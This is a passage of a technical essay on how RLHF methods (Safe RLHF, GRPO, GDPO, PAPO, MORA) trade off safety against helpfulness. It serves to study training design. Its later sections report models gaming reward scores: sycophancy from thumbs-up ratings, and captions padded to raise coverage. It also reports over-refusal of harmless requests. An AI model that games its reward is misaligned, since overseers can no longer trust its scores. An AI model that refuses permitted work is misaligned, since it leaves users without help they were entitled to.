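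That result is less certain than it looks because the cost model that scored the answers had learned only from comparisons, so nothing fixed zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. GPT-4o-mini, a more independent judge, compared the models on a separate set of harmful prompts. It rated the 97% model less harmful than *Safe RLHF* in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

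### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods depend on the cost model, whose errors can let through too many unsafe answers or cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose it gave A a safety score of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The best model under a limit of 0.8 would answer with A a third of the time, and its measured safety would be exactly 0.8, but its true safety would be 0.67. If the cost model instead gave both overviews 0.7, the best model would refuse a third of the time, even though B is safe enough.

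The first cost model in *Safe RLHF* classified 95.62% of test answers correctly, but the next two were right on only 84.54% and 85.88%. The last one therefore misclassified about one answer in seven, while people found only 2.45% of the final assistant's answers harmful. It is hard to enforce a limit of one harmful answer in a thousand with a cost model that is wrong so often.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model marked the answer unsafe even though it recommended calling a locksmith. The cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* assistant as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were.

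I would treat the figure of 94 with caution. Peng and colleagues found that a published *Safe RLHF* cost model classified 90.58% of the assistant's answers as safe on other prompts, so the result may depend heavily on the prompts or on how the researchers ran the model. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting their own cost model. One of their explanations is that comparisons between safe answers outnumber the safety labels and push the costs of some safe answers above zero. But the training formula in *Safe RLHF* includes both answers' labels for every comparison, so the labels shouldn't be outnumbered.

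Pandit and colleagues instead use a classifier trained only on safety labels and a fixed penalty that applies only while the average is over the limit. In the burglary example, any penalty above 0.43 per point of missing safety would lead to the six-to-one mixture, so training wouldn't have to search for an exact value. People preferred the new assistant's answers to those of *Safe RLHF* by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and 602 to 503 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so either could explain the improvement.

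### Checking that the model meets the limit

Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that training will meet it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tried five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. In a single trial, *Safe RLHF* met the three loosest limits but missed −9 and −12.

Their own method met all five. It adds a margin for statistical uncertainty to the average cost during training, then tests the finished model on prompts it hasn't seen. The model passes only if

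average cost + margin ≤ limit

The margin shrinks as the number of test prompts grows. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 8 and the limit is 0. With 100 prompts, the margin for 90% confidence is about 1.03, and the model fails. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is 0.16, and the model passes. If a model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the previous one.

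The guarantee covers only the average cost that the cost model predicts, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test used. A developer who sets a limit on the share of harmful answers could have people label the test answers instead. To be 95% confident that at most one answer in a thousand is harmful, they would need to check about 3,000 answers and find none harmful.

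## Does the trained model follow the trade-off the formula states?

Giving usefulness and safety equal weights often doesn't give them equal influence on training. Training responds to differences between answers, so a score that barely varies has little influence even if its weight is large. Suppose usefulness typically varies by 0.2 between answers to the same prompt, and safety by only 0.02. With equal weights, usefulness influences training about ten times as strongly as safety.

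*MO-GRPO* (2025) puts this into a formula. If the scores are unrelated to each other, each one's correlation with the training signal is

correlation = standard deviation of the score ÷ standard deviation of the total

In this example, the standard deviation of the total is √(0.2² + 0.02²), or 0.201. The training signal therefore has a correlation of 0.995 with usefulness and 0.0995 with safety.

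The developer can rescale the scores to a common spread before training, but the spread changes as the model learns. Once nearly all its answers are safe, the safety scores bunch together and lose influence again.

### Scoring each answer against its group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically between four and 16. The algorithm adds up each answer's scores and compares the total with the rest of the group:

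advantage = (answer's total − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt on the same scale but discards information.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, shows that an answer passing two tests can get the same advantage as an answer passing only one. Its example uses a group of two answers and two pass-or-fail tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71.

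Leaving out the division fixes this example, because the advantages become ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small model this way to call software tools, it didn't learn the required format in any of five runs.

### Normalizing each score separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps:

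1. For each score separately, subtract the group average and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the developer's weights and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums again across the whole batch, which contains the answers to many prompts.

The last step keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds more scores. Before that step, passing one test in the two-test example now earns 0.71, and passing both earns 1.41.

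The table shows the results of both methods on the burglary answers, with equal weights on usefulness and safety and no coherence score. The GDPO column gives the values before the batch step.

| Answer | Usefulness, normalized | Safety, normalized | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and operational | 1.13 | −1.49 | −0.85 | −0.35 |
| B: a general overview | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
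| C: a flat refusal | −1.29 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.61 |
| D: a rambling overview | −0.08 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

A and C tie under GRPO because their scores have the same total. GDPO separates them, but it ranks the dangerous answer above the refusal. The safety scores in this group vary slightly more than the usefulness scores, so GDPO shrinks them more, and a point of usefulness counts for 12% more than a point of safety. With GDPO, equal weights give the two scores equal influence within each group, but how much usefulness makes up for a lost point of safety still depends on which answers the model writes.

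### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and coding. In the tool-use test, one score measured whether the model called the right tools and the other whether it used the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller: 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting.

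In the mathematics test, the models earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word pieces). The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | With GRPO | With GDPO | Over the limit before | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
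| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures with every model, but all three models were still less accurate after training than before. On four other sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate with the smallest model, but the two methods were about equally accurate with the larger two. When a third score was added for code that runs without errors, GDPO mostly reduced bugs and overlong answers, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

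### When lowering a weight changes nothing

In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested whether weights work as intended by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by no more than 1.3 points with either method. The model clearly started writing longer answers only at 0.25.

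They attribute this to correctness being harder to achieve than a short length. Suppose a model can either work through a problem at length, which produces a correct answer 30% of the time, or write something short, which always earns the length point. Working through the problem earns more on average only if correctness counts for over 3.3 times as much as length. Lowering the length weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raises that ratio from 2 to 4, which is enough to make working through the problem earn more.

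Giving the model the length point only when its answer was also correct worked better than lowering the weight on length. With this gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length had a steady, predictable effect once the gate was in place.

*What Broke & Why* also supports using gates. In its logs, four attempts to train with variants of GDPO failed to beat a single reward that gave credit for secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the comparison reflects the difficulty of building these systems as much as the method itself.

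Liu and colleagues did not test GDPO on safety. A safety version of their gate would give credit for usefulness only when an answer is safe enough. OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, which has a similar effect because a safety score of zero cancels any credit for helpfulness.

### Magnifying trivial differences in safety

Normalizing each score separately exaggerates small differences. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.97 for safety, and the only other answer in the group scores 0.5 and 0.98. Most developers would prefer the first. But in a group of two, GDPO turns any difference, however small, into ±0.71. The first answer gets +0.71 for usefulness and −0.71 for safety, and the second gets the reverse, so the two tie even though they differ by 0.4 in usefulness and only 0.01 in safety.

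Such small differences are often noise in the safety model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in the training update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Halving the reward's standard deviation therefore makes this minimum four times as large.

GRPO can magnify a trivial difference too, but mainly when the answers tie on everything else. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this in AI agents given a small extra reward at each step. When every attempt at a task failed, the extra reward could be almost the only difference between the attempts, so the division scaled it up to full size and cancelled its weight. Varying the weight over a tenfold range didn't consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed every time.

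Magnifying a difference is useful when the difference is real. If 15 answers in a group of 16 pass a safety check and one fails, the failure gets −3.75 for safety and the others get +0.25 each, so training pushes hard against a rare dangerous answer. A developer could keep this benefit and reduce the noise by scoring safety in coarse steps. Answers at 0.97 and 0.98 would then get the same safety score, so safety would not affect the choice between them.

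Later work adjusts GDPO in other ways. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) changes the weights as the model learns to score well on some of the values. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between scores, which matter if a halo effect makes two scores partly measure the same impression.

### Protecting the primary score

Some developers want safety to come first, with usefulness deciding between answers that are safe enough. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for this, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*.

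The paper addresses a problem called advantage priority inversion. In the burglary table, the refusal has a normalized safety score of +0.68 and a usefulness score of −1.29, which sum to −0.61. Training would therefore make the refusal less likely, even though it is the safest answer. A lower weight on usefulness makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the scores vary from answer to answer.

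PAPO normalizes the primary and secondary scores separately, as GDPO does, then combines them according to whether they agree. If both are positive or both are negative, it adds them:

combined = primary + α × secondary

If they have opposite signs, it shrinks the primary score instead:

combined = primary × (1 − tanh(α × |secondary| ÷ |primary|))

The constant α sets the strength of the secondary score. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a strong conflict can push the combined score close to zero but never past it.

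With safety as the primary score and α set to 1, the refusal gets 0.68 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.03. The dangerous answer gets −0.53, the general overview 0.63 and the rambling overview 0.33. The refusal now ranks above the dangerous answer, and the general overview still ranks above the refusal. PAPO then normalizes these values within the group, which moves the refusal slightly below zero but leaves the ranking unchanged.

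The "safety first" guarantee is only that an answer with above-average safety for its group ranks higher than one with below-average safety. When two answers are on the same side of the average, the less safe one can still rank higher. For example, an answer that scores −1 for safety and +1 for usefulness gets −0.24 overall, while one that scores −0.5 for both gets −1. Even if every answer in the group is dangerous, training still favours some of them.

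Yuan and colleagues tested PAPO with Qwen3-8B, mainly on mathematics and tool use. Accuracy was the primary score in both, and the secondary scores rewarded staying within 8,000 tokens and making fewer tool calls.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Within length limit | Tool-use accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 0.33 |
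| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 0.25 |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 0.33 |

The mathematics figures are averages over six sets of problems, two of which contain only 30 problems each, so a few lucky answers could change them. When the researchers sampled several answers to each problem, PAPO kept its lead in accuracy over GDPO (60.0% against 52.3%) but stayed within the length limit less often (89.9% against 97.7%). The GDPO model also appears to have earned the length point for wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't test PAPO against the gate that had worked well for Liu and colleagues.

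For the safety test, Yuan and colleagues kept the training setup of *Safe RLHF-V* but replaced its adjustable multiplier with PAPO, treating safety as primary and helpfulness as secondary. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models that handle images and tested them on two sets of risky requests. They report that PAPO consistently improved safety while preserving strong helpfulness. On one model, it was the safest of the methods compared, and its helpfulness was the best or close to it. The comparison included standard RLHF and *Safe RLHF-V* but not GRPO or GDPO. It therefore supports prioritizing safety rather than adjusting a multiplier, but it doesn't show how much a simpler gate would have achieved.

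### What the available answers allow

Even a formula that works as intended can only select from the answers the model is able to write. Of these answers, one is on the Pareto frontier if no other is better on one dimension and at least as good on the rest. Judged on usefulness and safety alone, A, B and C are on the frontier in the burglary example, but D isn't, because B is just as safe and more useful.

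A weighted sum can't reach every answer on the frontier. In the earlier example where B scored only 0.5 on both dimensions, no weights could put it first, even though it would be on the frontier if A and the refusal were the only alternatives. A mixture of answers has the same average weighted sum as a single answer with the mixture's average ratings. A model that gives A half the time and refuses half the time averages 0.5 for usefulness and 0.6 for safety, so it is as useful as B and safer. On a graph of usefulness against safety, B would lie below the straight line from A to the refusal. For any answer below that line, whatever the weights, at least one end of the line has a higher weighted sum.

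But each user gets either dangerous detail or no help, not the average of the two, while B would give everyone a moderate answer. A limit on average safety has the same weakness. Multiplying the scores avoids it here because B then scores highest, at 0.25, compared with 0.18 for A and 0.10 for the refusal.

The best combinations of safety and usefulness a model can reach may change as it becomes more capable. A more capable model may write answers that are both safer and more useful, which may be part of the reason GPT-5 improved on both measures. It is harder to tell whether training with ratings makes better combinations possible or only moves a model among those it could already reach.

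### Agents that became safer by helping less

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that training only moved AI agents along the frontier between helpfulness and safety. Most of the study's 144 tasks, which used simulated tools, were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't state the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and updated the record, which earned 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead, which earned 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

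Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. Some runs used safety ratings, some helpfulness ratings, some one and then the other, and some the average of the two. Safety and helpfulness changed in opposite directions, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation between runs. Training on the average produced another point on the same line, and none of the models learned a strategy that was both safe and helpful.

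The ratings don't explain this trade-off. Plaut had removed every mention of safety from the instructions for rating helpfulness, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01). An agent could also earn full marks on both by using its tools to check what was safe before acting, and the training data included examples from models that did well on both. One AI grader gave GPT-5 an average of 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B.

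The order of training also mattered. Models trained on safety first kept 84% of their safety gain after later training on helpfulness, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. Models trained in the opposite order kept only about 4% to 11% of their gain in helpfulness. The same two sets of ratings therefore produced different balances, which a developer couldn't have predicted from the weights. Plaut can't rule out the simpler explanation that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

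The study covers one training method, one benchmark and fairly weak models. The datasets for the combined score were also much smaller, with 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while each of the others had more than 10,000. Extra passes through the data made up for only some of the difference. The result is good evidence that averaging two scores doesn't automatically produce a good compromise, but not that safety and helpfulness must conflict.

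### Are the training prompts to blame?

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts. Safety datasets consist largely of plainly harmful requests, which a model can hardly answer both safely and helpfully. On such prompts, more than 30% of the sampled answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't raise the safety-helpfulness ceiling. When the researchers trained models on the best and worst of these samples, over 99% of the models' answers were harmless, but their helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54% however many answers the researchers had sampled.

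The MORA method rewrites the prompts. It first finds prompts that tend to produce unhelpful answers. A language model then merges each one with a question that calls for a different quality, producing several versions. The model being trained answers each version many times, and MORA keeps a version only if some of the answers are safe and others aren't. Among the versions it keeps, MORA picks the one with the widest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and trains the model on that pair.

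When 5,856 of these prompts replaced the pure safety data, the trained model gave harmless answers 96.5% of the time and had a 79.1% win rate for helpfulness. The best rival results were 95.0% for harmlessness and 75.0% for helpfulness, each from a different method. The paper reports an average gain of 4.6 points over the best rival, although its own figures imply 5.8.

These results don't show that MORA resolved the conflict within a single answer. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on a set of harmful requests and helpfulness on a separate set of general instructions. A model could score high on both by flatly refusing the harmful requests and following the general instructions well. A test on dual-use questions, such as the one about burglars, would be more informative.

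The agent study also suggests that prompts are only part of the explanation. Most of Plaut's tasks already called for both help and caution, yet the trained models still gave up one for the other. Better prompts make good compromises possible, but the model also has to learn to find them, which may take more examples or a different training method.

A method designed to avoid the trade-off can still leave some of it in place. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models with four safety-related scores, for recognizing danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering constructive advice. When a safety update would have damaged a model's general reasoning, they removed the conflicting part of the update. The models became much safer and kept their reasoning ability, but a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 47.7%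 of harmless requests. Adding training on harmless requests cut that to 22.3%, while the share of unsafe answers on other tests rose from 1.0% to about 4%, a trade-off many developers would accept.

### Exploiting one of the scores

The model can also raise a score without improving the quality that score is supposed to measure. Thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in this way. Splitting the reward into separate scores doesn't prevent this, and each extra score adds errors that the model can exploit.

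*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model to write image captions. One rival model, CapRL, improved by 12.6 points on a test of how useful its captions were for answering questions about the image. But its captions became about three times as long, and its overall preference score fell by 16.6 points. A longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to a given question, even if it is tedious to read or partly invented.

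Ye and colleagues instead scored accuracy, coverage and writing quality, and normalized each score separately, as in GDPO. The writing score counted only if the caption's length was reasonably close to a reference caption's. Their model gained 5.0 points on the question test and 30.2 on overall preference, and its captions became about a third longer. In this case, the extra scores limited the exploitation because a caption padded to gain coverage lost points on the other scores.

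Giving a suspect score a smaller weight may not prevent it from dominating training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found in its experiments that changing the weights affected when a secondary score became dominant, but not the final outcome. A model that looks well balanced after a short run could therefore still end up optimized for the wrong score after a longer one.

Developers can catch some of this by tracking each score separately and by testing with a grader not used in training. Plaut used two AI graders and always evaluated a model with the one that had not rated its training data. This shows when a model has learned one grader's quirks, but it misses errors that both graders share.
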